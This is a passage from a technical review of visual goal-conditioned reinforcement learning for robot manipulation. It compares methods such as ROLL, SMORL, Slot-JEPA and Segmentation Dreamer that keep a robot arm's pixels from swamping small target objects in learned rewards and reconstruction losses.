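1. The robot moves at random over an empty table while the camera records 2,000 images. A standard background-subtraction program learns the usual colours of each pixel. Because the arm keeps moving, the usual colours are those of the background, and the program marks any pixel with an unusual colour as foreground.
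2. With no objects on the table, all of the foreground is robot. These masks serve as training labels for a network that learns to pick out the robot's pixels.
3. Someone then puts an object on the table. The foreground now contains the robot and the object. Subtracting the robot's pixels leaves an object mask, and the program blanks out everything else.

The system has two VAEs. The scene-VAE encodes the whole image, and the policy takes this code as its input because it needs to know where the arm is. The object-VAE encodes only the masked image. Its code supplies the goal and the reward,

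$$r = -\lVert z^{s} - z^{s}_g \rVert^2,$$

where $z^{s}$ is the object code of the current image and $z^{s}_g$ that of the goal image. The arm's pose in the goal image then has no effect on the reward, provided that the masks are correct.

Wang and colleagues trained the object-VAE on 2,000 masked images with the object in random places, then froze it. Encoders are usually trained on whatever images the robot collects, and may leave out an object that the robot rarely moved. Random placement avoids this risk, but someone has to place the object by hand.

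ROLL needs no labelled examples of the object, but it does use some prior knowledge. The robot-segmentation network was at first trained only on images of empty tables, and it worked better once the researchers pasted synthetic objects into those images. They made the synthetic objects from masks of objects similar to those in the tests.

### When the arm hides the object

Removing the arm's pixels leaves a hole wherever the arm was in front of the object. If the arm covers the puck completely, the masked image is empty and its code contains no information about the puck's position. This is common in pushing, because the hand has to be next to the puck.

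ROLL therefore passes the object code through a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries information from one frame to the next. Objects usually move smoothly and the arm usually hides them only briefly, so earlier frames give a good estimate of where a hidden object is. One part of the LSTM's training loss makes it reproduce the code it receives. Another part, the matching loss, teaches it to cope with gaps. The program takes a sequence of $T$ masked images, deletes half of the object's pixels from a random frame $t$, and encodes both versions of the sequence. The loss is the average squared gap between the two sets of codes from that frame on:

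$$L_{\text{matching}} = \frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\lVert z_i^{s} - z_i^{s,*}\rVert^2,$$

where the star marks codes from the damaged sequence. A similar loss trains the object-VAE to give a damaged image the same code as the intact one.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues deleted 85% of the puck's pixels from single frames. They encoded each damaged frame, found the undamaged frame with the nearest code, and compared the puck's true positions in the two:

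| Encoder of the masked image | Average error in the puck's position |
|---|---|
| Object-VAE alone | 3.1 cm |
| With LSTM, no matching loss | 2.2 cm |
| With LSTM and matching loss | about 1 cm |

An error of 3 cm is serious here, since the puck's goal positions spanned an area of only about 1 by 5 cm. The policy also has to handle occlusion in this task, because the arm covers much of the puck while pushing it. With neither the LSTM nor the matching loss, the policy learned very poorly. With the LSTM alone, it learned more slowly and much less reliably than with both. The researchers ran these comparisons only on the task with the worst occlusion, so the two components probably matter less on other tasks. On a similar task where the arm rarely hides the puck, giving the matching loss too much weight in the object-VAE's training made learning slightly worse.

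### ROLL against Skew-Fit

The main comparison used five simulated tasks with images of 48 by 48 pixels: pushing a puck, pushing it around a hurdle in two different layouts, opening a door, and lifting a ball. Each method ran with six random seeds. The score measured only the object's distance from its goal (or the door's angle), so a policy got no credit for positioning the arm correctly. The lifting task, which came from Skew-Fit, already made its object easier to see. The gripper holds a cube, and the simulator draws a larger ball over it.

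ROLL learned much faster than Skew-Fit and finished closer to the goal in every task except door opening, where the final results were similar. Masking may have mattered less there because a door isn't a small object.

The gap was especially large in the two hurdle tasks. Their goal images show the puck in one corridor and the hand in another, at least 10 cm away, so a policy can't solve the task by moving the hand to its pictured position and hitting the puck on the way. When the goal image showed the hand and puck apart, Skew-Fit always matched the arm's position instead of the puck's. RIG's real-robot average of 4.5 cm doesn't separate out these cases.

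Wang and colleagues also tested the distances directly. For each task, they plotted the latent distance between one goal image and a set of other images against the object's true distance from its goal. In all five tasks, the object-VAE's distance followed the true distance much more closely than the scene-VAE's did. These plots are close to the one the NIPS reviewer had requested for RIG, but each uses a single goal image, so they don't show how much the relationship varies with the goal. Door opening is an exception to the general pattern, since the better distance didn't produce a better final policy.

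These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask. Wang and colleagues gave Skew-Fit's VAE the same pre-training images as ROLL's scene-VAE, but ROLL's object-VAE had another 2,000 images with the object in random places, and Skew-Fit had no equivalent. Some of ROLL's advantage could come from this wider coverage. Training Skew-Fit's encoder on the unmasked versions of those images would have separated the two effects. The length of the code is a less likely explanation, because on the plain pushing task Skew-Fit did slightly worse when the researchers gave its code six dimensions instead of four.

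ROLL's results suggest that its whole-scene code contained at least rough information about the puck, and that the reward was the weak point. The policy receives the object code of the goal, but its only information about the puck's current position comes from the scene-VAE. In one of the hurdle tasks, the puck's starting position varied by up to 8 cm along the corridor, and ROLL still learned to deliver it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a policy could find the puck blindly by sweeping the arm along a narrow corridor. ROLL's scene-VAE also continued to train on images from ROLL's own practice, in which the puck presumably moved more than it did in Skew-Fit's.

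The method depends on a static background. Anything else that moves, such as a person or a swaying cable, would look like an object, and shifting the camera would turn most of the image into foreground. Wang and colleagues had planned to test ROLL on a physical robot, but the pandemic disrupted access to their laboratory, and no ROLL policy ran on a real arm. They showed that the segmentation could work on real images after they added a depth camera to handle shadows and reflections.

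### One entry for each object

ROLL's mask leaves all the objects in one image, which the object-VAE turns into a single code. If a large box and a small puck are both on the table, the box can outweigh the puck just as the arm did. Object-centric encoders deal with this by giving each object its own entry in the code, so a program can measure the distance object by object.

Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*, introduced such a method, called SMORL. Its encoder, SCALOR, learns from video by reconstruction with an information penalty, much like a VAE. For each object it finds, it produces a "what" vector for appearance and a "where" vector for position and size. SMORL picks one object from the goal image, finds the entry in the current image that looks most like it, and compares the two locations:

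$$r = -\lVert z^{\text{where}}_{\hat{k}} - z^{\text{where}}_g\rVert, \qquad \hat{k} = \arg\min_k \lVert z^{\text{what}}_k - z^{\text{what}}_g\rVert.$$

If nothing in the current image looks similar enough, the robot receives a fixed penalty. Under this reward, moving a small puck 5 cm in the image counts for as much as moving a large box 5 cm. The arm is represented separately, so it doesn't affect the puck's reward unless the system confuses the two. During practice, SMORL generates goals by choosing a detected object and sampling a new location for it. At test time, it handles the objects in the goal image one by one.

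Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL with RIG and Skew-Fit on one and two pucks, with five seeds each. When the pucks always started in the same places in front of the arm, SMORL did about as well as the better of the other two methods. When the pucks started in random places, it did significantly better than both. With two pucks, RIG showed no progress after a million steps, while SMORL was still improving. SMORL remained well behind an agent that knew the true positions, and the researchers suspected that hidden objects, missed detections, noise and matching errors caused the gap.

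Some of SMORL's benefit comes from handling one object at a time and is unrelated to vision. When Zadaianchuk and colleagues replaced the images with true coordinates, SMORL could rearrange three or four objects, but an ordinary agent that had to place them all at once could not. With two objects, the ordinary agent did about as well as SMORL. The image tests used at most two pucks, so their results are reasonable evidence that the object-by-object encoding itself helps.

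SMORL matches objects by appearance because tracking them failed in an earlier version. That version used SCALOR's tracker, which follows each entry from frame to frame and assumes that two objects can't be in the same place. In a camera image, this assumption fails whenever one object passes in front of another. The agent learned to hold the arm directly over the puck until the tracker transferred the puck's entry to the arm. Although each object had its own entry, the agent could again get the reward without bringing the puck to its goal, this time by moving the arm there instead.

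### Matching sets of particles

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) wanted a policy that could handle several objects at once, for example when one cube has to enter a narrow corridor before another. Their encoder, Deep Latent Particles, is a VAE whose code is a set of particles. Each particle has a position, size, depth, transparency and a description of what the image looks like around it. The policy receives the particles of the current and goal images from two cameras and learns which particles correspond.

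The reward also needs a correspondence. Let $X$ be the current particles and $Y$ the goal particles, and let $X_j$ contain the current particles that look most like goal particle $y_j$. The distance is

$$d(X,Y) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j:\,X_j \neq \emptyset}\frac{1}{|X_j|+\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in X_j} D(x,y_j) \;+\; \text{the same with } X \text{ and } Y \text{ exchanged},$$

where $J$ is the number of goal particles with at least one match, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $D$ measures how far apart two particles are in position. If several current particles match the same goal particle, they share its weight. This limits the influence of a large object that takes up many particles, although such an object can still count several times if it also has many particles in the goal image.

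The formula by itself would include the arm, so Haramati and colleagues trained a small classifier to discard the robot's particles before computing the reward. They labelled the particles in 20 images, which took five minutes. Unlike ROLL's background subtraction, this method doesn't need a static scene.

To find out what the learned reward costs, they also trained the same policy with rewards from the cubes' true positions. An episode counted as a success only if every cube ended up near its goal:

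| Method, all learning from images | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Haramati and colleagues, reward from true positions | 96.8% | 91.9% |
| Haramati and colleagues, reward from particles | 76.5% | 58.0% |
| SMORL, reward from particles | 83.8% | 50.9% |

The policy sees the same particles in the first two rows, so the drop of 20 to 34 percentage points comes from the reward. Haramati and colleagues attribute it to noise in the particles and to occlusion, which becomes more likely with every added cube. SMORL's reward involves only one object at a time, which they suggest makes it slightly more consistent. In this comparison, SMORL used the same particle encoder instead of SCALOR.

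They also tested a whole-scene code by training a version of their agent on the single code of a β-VAE, as in RIG, but with several camera views and a reward based on the cubes' true positions. It learned to push one cube, though less efficiently than the object-centric methods. With more than one cube, it didn't learn at all. The reward didn't use pixels, so pixel bias in the reward can't explain this failure. Either the code lacked some of the cubes' positions or the policy couldn't extract them. An agent that received the true coordinates as one long list also did much worse than the object-centric agents, so at least part of the difficulty is learning from an unstructured list of numbers.

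Matching objects by appearance can fail when the encoder misrepresents their colours. When Haramati and colleagues tested cubes in colours that the encoder had never seen, it represented them as the nearest familiar colour, brown as green and orange as yellow. Shading could make the encoder assign one colour to a cube in the goal image and another to the same cube on the table. The encoder could also assign the same colour to two different cubes. In both cases, the system may compare the wrong objects.

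### Transporting masks

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, apply the idea to a world model and change what the encoder has to reconstruct. They start from V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video encoder that describes each small patch of an image with a list of features. Their system summarises the scene in 16 slots. Each slot has a feature vector $s_k$ and a mask $m_{k,n}$, which gives the degree to which patch $n$ belongs to slot $k$. Training makes the slots rebuild the features $z_n$ of every patch:

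$$z_n \approx \sum_{k=1}^{16} m_{k,n}\, s_k.$$

This is still a reconstruction loss, but it compares features instead of pixel colours. The slots' features stay the same while the robot plans, and only the masks change. Given a possible action, the world model predicts where each mask will move. The planner then chooses actions whose predicted masks come closest to those of the goal image.

Wen and colleagues compare two masks using unbalanced optimal transport, which finds the least work needed to reshape one mask into the other, as if each were a pile of sand. Moving a unit of mask from one patch to another adds the squared distance between them to the total. The method can also add or remove mask for a penalty, which helps when something hides part of the object. Unlike pixel error, this total falls as an object approaches its goal even before the two overlap, at least while moving the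 mask adds less to the total than deleting it and recreating it elsewhere.

The transport cost gives large objects more weight than small ones because Wen and colleagues don't divide masks by their area. If an arm covers 40 patches and a cube covers one, moving the arm's mask a short way adds 40 times as much to the transport cost as moving the cube's mask the same distance. They also weight each slot by how much its mask differs between the current and goal images, to keep the static background from dominating. A misplaced arm changes more patches than a misplaced cube, so this weighting increases the arm's share further. Dividing each mask by its area would remove the first effect but amplify errors in small masks.

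The system nonetheless did well on 108 simulated tasks with a robot arm. Two comparison systems used V-JEPA 2.1's patch features without slots and compared them patch by patch. One had the original predictor and the other had Slot-JEPA's new predictor, which looks up relevant earlier movements:

| Task | V-JEPA 2.1 | V-JEPA 2.1 with new predictor | Slot-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object | 72% | 89% | 100% |
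| Pick it up | 63% | 73% | 90% |
| Rotate it | 20% | 43% | 83% |
| Place it in a container | 0% | 40% | 77% |
| All 108 cases | 35% | 58% | 86% |

The new predictor accounts for 23 of the 51 points between the first and last columns. The slots and the transport distance together account for the other 28. That figure may understate their contribution, because on rotating and placing tasks the two comparison systems received the target's true position as a guide until the hand was within 30 cm of it, whereas Slot-JEPA used only the goal images.

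Wen and colleagues tested the transport distance separately by removing it from the planner and keeping a patch-by-patch comparison of masks. Success fell from 92% to 82% when pushing a T-shaped block and from 58% to 50% when pushing unfamiliar shapes. Each task had 50 cases, so the drops amount to five and four cases.

Slot-JEPA's results don't establish whether its goal distance gives enough weight to the object. The researchers report that this distance followed physical progress much better than the distance between patches did, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 against 0.35 to 0.53 for the original system. But they measured progress by the pose of the hand and the opening of the gripper, not by the object's position, so an encoder that tracked the arm well could score highly without representing the object. In the longer tasks, the robot was also given two goal images in sequence,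 taken from a successful run in which it grasped the object before moving it. Matching the hand's pose in those images completes much of the task. The success rates for rotating and placing are better evidence than the correlations, because those tasks require the object to move. However, the tests don't include the awkward case of ROLL's hurdle tasks, where the goal image shows the hand and the object far apart.

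### Small objects can vanish from slots too

An object-by-object distance only works if the encoder finds the object. When a reconstruction loss trains the slots, leaving out a small object adds little to the loss, just as in an ordinary VAE. Slot-JEPA divides its images into 576 patches, so a cube that fits within a single patch affects one of 576 terms in the loss. Reconstructing features instead of pixels changes how much an error on that patch adds to the loss, but the loss is still a sum over the whole image.

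*Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained slots to rebuild the features of DINOv2, another pretrained image encoder, for robot tasks. Small objects such as cubes covered few patches and often merged with the robot or the background. To fix this, the paper segmented the training images into robot, background and individual objects, and penalised slots whose masks didn't match these segments. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) describes the same failure in ordinary images. Its method separates foreground from background before assigning objects to slots, and very small objects tend to end up in the background at that first stage.

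If a cube shares a slot with the robot, the robot's motion dominates the slot's mask, and the distance still barely reflects the cube. If the cube shares a slot with the background, the cube's motion barely changes a very large mask. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot in their system may combine several objects or contain only part of one.

This kind of failure can also be hard to notice. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that planning success closely follows slot quality until each slot captures its object well. But the usual label-free measures of slot quality became less informative when the objects that mattered were small relative to the scene. Slots that had lost the cube could therefore still score well.

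Separate entries thus stop an object's size from affecting the distance, at least in SMORL, but size still affects whether the object is detected. A detected puck influences the distance as much as any other object, while an undetected one has no influence, and SMORL's fixed penalty for a missing object doesn't indicate where the robot should look.

### Rewarding the size of a mask

A detector trained on large collections of labelled images can find objects without relying on a reconstruction loss. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses detectors that can find objects beyond a fixed list of categories, and drops the goal image and the latent distance. At every step, a detector marks the target object in the camera image with a filled box. The policy receives this mask as an extra layer of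 the image, so it can handle a new object without having learned what that object looks like.

The mask can supply the reward as well. If the mask $m$ covers a fraction $R'$ of an image of height $H$ and width $W$, the reward is

$$R' = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\{m_{ij} > 0\}, \qquad R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10R'}} - 1.$$

The reward is about 0.05 when the mask covers 1% of the image, 0.46 when it covers 10%, and 0.99 when it covers half. The reward rises fastest when the mask is small, so the robot gets a useful signal while the target is still far away. Shahriar and colleagues also subtract 1 at each step to encourage speed.

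The reward needs a camera that moves with the robot. With a camera near the hand, the target looks larger as the hand approaches, so the size of its mask indicates how close the hand is. In a fixed camera's view, an untouched object stays the same size wherever the hand goes. Moving the hand in front of the object could shrink its visible area and lower the reward.

In simulation, policies with masks reached within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, for both familiar objects and ones held out of training. Policies given the target's true position did so in about 99%. The mask policies had learned from a reward based on the true distance to the target, so their result shows that a mask is a good way to tell a policy which object to reach. Shahriar and colleagues tested the mask-size reward in a separate experiment. Policies trained with it reached the target in a similar number of steps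 to those trained with the true-distance reward, and their training was more stable.

They then trained a simulated arm to pick objects up. Here the robot earned the mask-size reward only if the mask lay between the gripper's fingers, and it earned further rewards for touching and lifting the object. Nine of eleven training runs achieved over 90% success, compared with two of eleven for policies that used true positions. In the unsuccessful runs, the hand hovered near the object without grasping it. Unlike a plain distance, the mask reward encouraged the robot to line up its fingers.

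On physical robots, results depended heavily on the detector. A policy trained in simulation and transferred to a real arm came within 15 cm of the target in 92% to 96% of trials, using the detector Grounding DINO. Another arm, trained entirely in the real world with the detector Detic, could reach its targets after 60,000 steps. When the researchers tried Grounding DINO in this second experiment, it often marked the wrong things as the target, so the agent pursued the reward from these false masks and failed to reach the objects. False detections do more harm during training than afterwards because the agent can learn to seek them out.

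Mask size does not depend on where an object should go, so a robot that has reached the puck gets a high reward wherever the puck is on the table. The method avoids the pixel bias by solving a different task. Moving the puck to a chosen place would require another measure, such as the distance between its mask and a target mask.

### Goals that include the arm

Removing the arm is a mistake when its pose is part of what the user wants. A person might want the robot to put a cup down and then withdraw its hand, or to point a camera at something without touching it. In the T-shaped block task used in Slot-JEPA, the pusher must finish in its own target pose. ROLL cannot represent such goals because it removes the arm from the goal image before encoding the image with the object-VAE.

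Methods with separate entries are more flexible. SMORL can treat the arm as one more object with its own target, and Haramati and colleagues' classifier affects only the reward, so a user could leave the classifier out. Someone still has to decide whether the arm counts toward the goal, because the goal image doesn't show this. Providing the answer takes only a few minutes of labelling if it holds for every goal the robot will receive, but if it changes from goal to goal, the user needs to provide it with each image.

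Leaving out the arm also removes guidance that the robot might need early in training. ROLL's reward doesn't change as the hand moves toward or away from the puck, only once the hand touches it. In ROLL's pushing tasks, the puck started about 10 cm from the hand in the plain version and 4 cm in one of the hurdle tasks, so random movements would often hit it. On a larger table, they might rarely hit it. By contrast, Shahriar and colleagues' reward guides the hand to the object but then gives no direction for moving it.

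## Second view: weight the pixels that matter

Supporters of the second view leave the encoder's input unchanged instead of hiding the arm. They still train the encoder by reconstruction, but they change how much each pixel's error counts toward the loss.

Proponents of this view keep the decoder because images give an encoder so much to learn from. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Make the Pertinent Salient* that a reward signal alone carries too little information and varies too much to train a good encoder. *StarWM* adds that an encoder trained without reconstruction may discard information the task needs.

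### What a weight changes

A weighted reconstruction loss multiplies the squared error on each pixel by a weight $w_i$:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2.$$

This has the same effect as multiplying pixel $i$ by $\sqrt{w_i}$ and then applying the ordinary loss. In the linear VAE, a weight of $w$ on every pixel an object can occupy therefore raises the object's variance from $\lambda$ to $w\lambda$. In the earlier example the puck had a variance of 1.5 and the arm 50, so a weight of about 33 on the puck's pixels makes them equal. The table shows how much of the squared latent distance comes from the arm when both objects are out of place:

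| Weight on the puck's pixels | Puck's variance | Arm's share, $s = 1$ | Arm's share, $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | 74% |
| 33 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 50% | 49% |

A small weight is enough to make the encoder represent a missing puck. At $s = 2$, any weight above 1.33 puts the puck over the threshold. But even with a very large weight, the arm still accounts for about half of the squared distance, because no dimension can contribute more than 4. Weighting can therefore restore a missing object, but it only partly corrects the imbalance when the arm outweighs the object. With a weight of 33, a robot that matches only the arm's pose still removes 29% of the unsquared distance that RIG uses as its reward, compared with 50% without the weight at $s = 1$.

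The limit is worse if the arm occupies several dimensions. In the earlier example, where the arm could be in ten places, its nine dimensions contributed 18 to the squared distance, so the arm accounts for at least 82% of the total however heavily the puck's pixels are weighted.

Lowering the arm's weight has little effect at first and then removes the arm from the code. At $s = 1$, cutting the weight to a tenth reduces the arm's squared distance only from 3.92 to 3.2. At a fiftieth, the arm's dimension collapses. A weight of zero has the same effect on the distance as masking the arm, and the same drawback, because a policy that receives this code gets no information about the hand's position.

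Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues tested whether pixel count and loss weight determine what a code keeps in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024). They trained Dreamer, the reconstruction-based world model, on a task in which a simulated arm has to bring its tip to a target drawn in the scene, and then shrank the target. Once the target was less than five pixels across, the model had trouble representing its position and the policy struggled to reach it. A one-pixel target worked about as badly as drawing no target and supplying its position only as a few coordinates.

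In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the target only as coordinates and multiplied its term in the reconstruction loss. Very large multipliers made the model represent the target and let the agent learn, on both this task and a cube-moving task. The best multiplier depended on the environment, and the researchers abandoned this approach because each new scene might need extensive tuning. The experiments support the threshold account of why an item goes missing. They don't test the distance between codes, because the agents learned from a reward based on true-to-scale positions instead.

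### Weights that move with the object

The calculation above assumes fixed weights that cover every place the puck could be. In practice, weights usually come from an object mask that covers only the puck's current position, which makes the weighting much weaker.

Suppose errors cost 33 times as much on the puck's current pixels as anywhere else. A decoder with no information about the puck's position can then draw a puck in both possible places, each at 97% of full contrast. The copy in the right place is almost perfect, and the copy in the wrong place costs little because it lies on cheap table pixels. For $K$ equally likely places, the average weighted error of the best such compromise is

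$$A c^2\,\frac{w(K-1)}{w+K-1}.$$

This is also the most that encoding the position can save. With two places, the maximum saving rises from 1.5 without weighting to 2.9 at a weight of 33, and no weight can raise it above 3. Fixed weights would have raised it to 50. With ten places, it rises from 2.7 to 21, compared with 90 for fixed weights.

A moving mask therefore works well only if the loss also penalizes drawing the object where it isn't. One solution is to train the decoder to predict the mask as well as the colours. Another is to use the masked image as the target, so that a stray puck on the blank background increases the loss as much as a missing one.

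### Segmentation masks

Kim and colleagues chose the masked image as the target. In their system, Segmentation Dreamer, the DreamerV3 encoder still receives the full camera image, but the decoder learns to reconstruct a version in which everything except the robot and the relevant objects is black. A moving background is always black in the target, so encoding it does not reduce the reconstruction error.

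The masks came either from the simulator or from a segmentation model that the researchers adapted with one, five or ten labelled images. Such models often miss part of the robot in some frames, and a decoder trained on those frames learns to leave that part out. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second decoder to predict the mask from the latent code. Where this decoder marked a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model did not, they ignored the colour error. With masks from a single labelled example, this raised the average return, out of a maximum of 1,000, from 486 to 619 for a running cheetah and from 557 to 730 for a running two-legged walker.

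The same experiments compared masking only the target with masking both the target and the input. Masking only the target gave a higher average return on five of six tasks, for example 846 against 689 for keeping a one-legged hopper upright. The exception was a reaching task, where the difference was well within the error. If a mask wrongly removes part of the input, the policy can't see that part, whereas a mistake in the target affects only training, after which Segmentation Dreamer doesn't need masks. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the second view over the first, although the tasks involve controlling a body rather than moving an object to a goal.

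What the mask includes also matters. On the cheetah task, even perfect masks of the cheetah's body gave worse results than training on images without distractions. Adding the ground to the masks, because it affects how the cheetah moves, made learning faster and brought the results close to those from distraction-free images.

Kim and colleagues also tested six manipulation tasks with driving videos in the background. Their method outperformed earlier ones overall, and by a wider margin with small objects, such as the button of a coffee machine. But the mask gives the robot and the object the same weight, so although the background no longer competes with the puck, the arm still does. The agents also learned from hand-designed rewards, so the results don't show whether the object would have influenced a latent distance enough.

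The foreground-weighted loss of Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, treats the arm and the object alike too. Their system, CD-LAM, encodes the change between two video frames, so that a world model can learn from videos of people without a record of their movements. A decoder receives the first frame $o_t$ and the code, and has to rebuild the next frame. With $M_t(p)$ for the mask at pixel $p$, the loss is

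$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p\in\Omega} W_t(p)\,\lVert \hat{o}_{t+1}(p)-o_{t+1}(p)\rVert^2, \qquad W_t = 1.0\,M_t + 0.02\,(1-M_t),$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all pixels. The segmentation model SAM3 supplies the mask, which covers the hand or robot together with the objects it handles. An error there costs 50 times as much as one in the background. If a background had as much variance as the arm in the linear example, this would reduce it from 50 to 1, which is exactly the threshold at $s = 1$. The small remaining weight keeps the overall picture consistent.

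CD-LAM reduced errors in the predicted motion by 26% to 42% compared with the system it started from, but the weighted loss accounts for only part of that reduction. In a separate test, removing this loss increased the motion error from 17.2 to 18.4 pixels, while removing another component, which groups similar actions together, increased it to 19.1.

The motion error is also a poor measure of what happens to a small object. It compares the movements of up to 16 points tracked on the hand, robot and objects. If the points fell at random on the arm and puck in the example, fewer than one on average would land on the puck. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary image quality is an even less reliable guide. It explained only 14% of the variation in motion error, so a prediction can look accurate while the robot in it moves wrongly.

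CD-LAM's code describes a change between frames, not a scene. The paper doesn't use it to measure the distance to a goal.

### A separate reconstruction for each object

Ferraro and colleagues had introduced a world model called FOCUS in 2023, which gives each object its own code and has a decoder rebuild the objects one at a time. A small network extracts the code $s^{\text{obj}}_t$ from the model's whole-scene state $s_t$. The object part of the loss, as Ferraro and colleagues describe it in their later paper, is

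$$-\log p(\hat{m}_t)\;-\;\log\sum_{\text{obj}} m^{\text{obj}}_t\,p_\theta(\hat{x}^{\text{obj}}_t\,|\,s^{\text{obj}}_t).$$

The second term scores each object's colours only inside its own mask $m^{\text{obj}}_t$. The first term makes the decoder predict the masks, so it can't draw an object in several places for free. This doesn't give small objects a higher weight, since a puck with 12 pixels still contributes 12 colour errors. But the separate code makes it possible to leave the arm out of the distance without removing it from the whole-scene state. The policy uses that state to locate the hand, and the reward depends only on the object's code:

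$$r = \frac{\hat{s}^{\text{obj}}_t\cdot s^{\text{obj}}_g}{\lVert \hat{s}^{\text{obj}}_t\rVert\,\lVert s^{\text{obj}}_g\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine similarity between the object's current code and its code in the goal, which is highest when the two point in the same direction.

The researchers trained all methods on the same kind of recorded data, a million steps per environment, and scored them by the object's position alone. The score is $\exp(-d/d_0)$, where $d$ is the object's distance from the goal and $d_0$ is the goal's distance from the origin, near which the object normally starts. A robot that never touches the object therefore scores about 0.37. When coordinates specified the goal, the average scores were:

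| Method | Move a cube | Place on a shelf | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| FOCUS | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Dreamer, policy also receives the goal coordinates | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| FOCUS, policy also receives the goal coordinates | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| FOCUS, object code as goal and reward | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Neither standard model did meaningfully better than leaving the object alone. Reconstructing the objects separately was not enough, because the goal coordinates were still too small a part of the loss. The third and fourth rows come closest to isolating the effect of separate reconstruction, because the policy receives the goal directly in both. FOCUS did much better on the cube task, but there was no difference on the other two.

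Ferraro and colleagues then replaced the coordinates with goal images, which they made by moving the object to its target in the simulator. They compared the object-code reward with LEXA, an earlier method that computes its reward from the whole-scene code. The version of LEXA that uses cosine similarity between the current and goal codes did best on the reaching task, where only the arm moves, but failed on all three object tasks because it matched the arm's pose. The object-code reward outperformed both versions of LEXA on those tasks, and it scored only about 10% lower with goal images than with coordinates.

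This is good evidence that a distance between object codes works better than one between whole-scene codes. But it isn't evidence for reweighting pixels, because the object code also removed the arm from the distance. The training data probably helped too, since the robot had collected them with an exploration method that seeks varied object states, and the inputs included object positions calculated from segmentation masks.

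### What a trained controller reacts to

A mask gives every part of an object the same importance. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, instead calculated the importance of each pixel from the behaviour of a trained controller $C$, a network that turns a camera image into an action:

1. Blank out a small square patch of the image and record how much the controller's action changes.
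2. Repeat this with the patch in every position.
3. Give each pixel the average change $H_i$ over all the patches that covered it.
4. Rescale these averages within each image to a score $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1, and set the pixel's weight to $w_i = w_l + (w_h - w_l)\,\psi_i$, where $w_l$ and $w_h$ are the lowest and highest weights.

These weights do not depend directly on an object's area. If hiding a small puck changes the action as much as hiding the whole hand, the puck's pixels can receive the highest weight.

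Geng and colleagues wanted to prove safety properties of camera-based controllers, which required a model of the images the camera would produce. Their network generates an image from the physical state, such as the position of a cart and the angle of its pole. It has no encoder and therefore no latent distance. The same weighting could be used in a VAE's loss, but they don't compare it with equal weights, so we don't know whether it helps even for their original purpose.

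Their results show that weighting pixels can miss what matters to a controller. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, a model trained only on the weighted loss produced accurate images, but the controller's actions on them differed from its actions on the real images by 0.25 on average. Adding a second loss that directly penalised this difference reduced it to 0.02 and slightly increased the pixel error.

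For a robot that is still learning, this source of weights is circular. A controller that has learned to match the arm and ignore the puck doesn't react when a patch covers the puck. The puck's pixels then receive a low weight, and the next encoder is even less likely to represent it. The method suits a robot that already performs its task well, but a learned goal distance is supposed to help the robot get to that point.

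### Attention trained by predicting actions

A robot's actions can always be recorded, even when it has no task. Several recent world models use these records to learn which parts of an image to focus on. A network learns to infer the action taken between two successive images, on the assumption that the parts of the image needed for this also matter for control.

*TaskSense* divides a 64-by-64-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid and predicts an attention value $m$ between 0 and 1 for each cell. It multiplies the image by these values before encoding it, and the decoder has to rebuild only the dimmed image. Because the decoder also receives the attention map, it can dim its own output in the same way. The squared error on a pixel is then

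$$(m_i x_i - m_i\hat{x}_i)^2 = m_i^2\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2,$$

so the attention acts as a weight of $m_i^2$. A penalty on the average attention encourages the model to ignore as much as possible, and the action-prediction loss stops it from ignoring everything.

Across six simulated control tasks with a random photographic background at every step, *TaskSense* raised average return from DreamerV3's 397 to 490. With plain backgrounds, it lowered the average from 777 to 708, and on one running task from 724 to 474. None of the six tasks requires a robot to move a separate object. For the running cheetah, attention was concentrated on the legs, with little even on the torso. The paper acknowledges that what predicts actions may differ from what earns reward in the long run.

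The arm's movement is enough to infer the action, so an untouched puck adds no information. Even when the arm is pushing the puck, the puck's movement is mostly redundant. A penalty on attention therefore favours attending only to the arm.

*StarWM* tests this weakness most thoroughly. Its model learns where to attend by predicting actions and by minimizing a second loss that makes the features of successive frames similar and those of unrelated frames different. It encodes the attended regions into a code used for prediction and control. A separate code, which the policy never receives, helps rebuild the rest of the image.

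In realistic videos of a robot arm with several blocks, the gripper received 8.7 times the attention that an even spread would give it, the moving block 6.1 times and the stationary blocks only 1.5 times. Part of this comes from where objects tend to be in the frame. A control for this, which applied each attention map to an unrelated frame, gave 2.8 for the gripper, 2.6 for the moving block and 2.0 for the stationary blocks, so the stationary blocks received no more attention than chance. The result for the moving block may overstate how well the model tracks it. A block covered less than half the area of one cell in the 8-by-8 attention grid, so a block in the gripper could have gained attention just from being next to the gripper.

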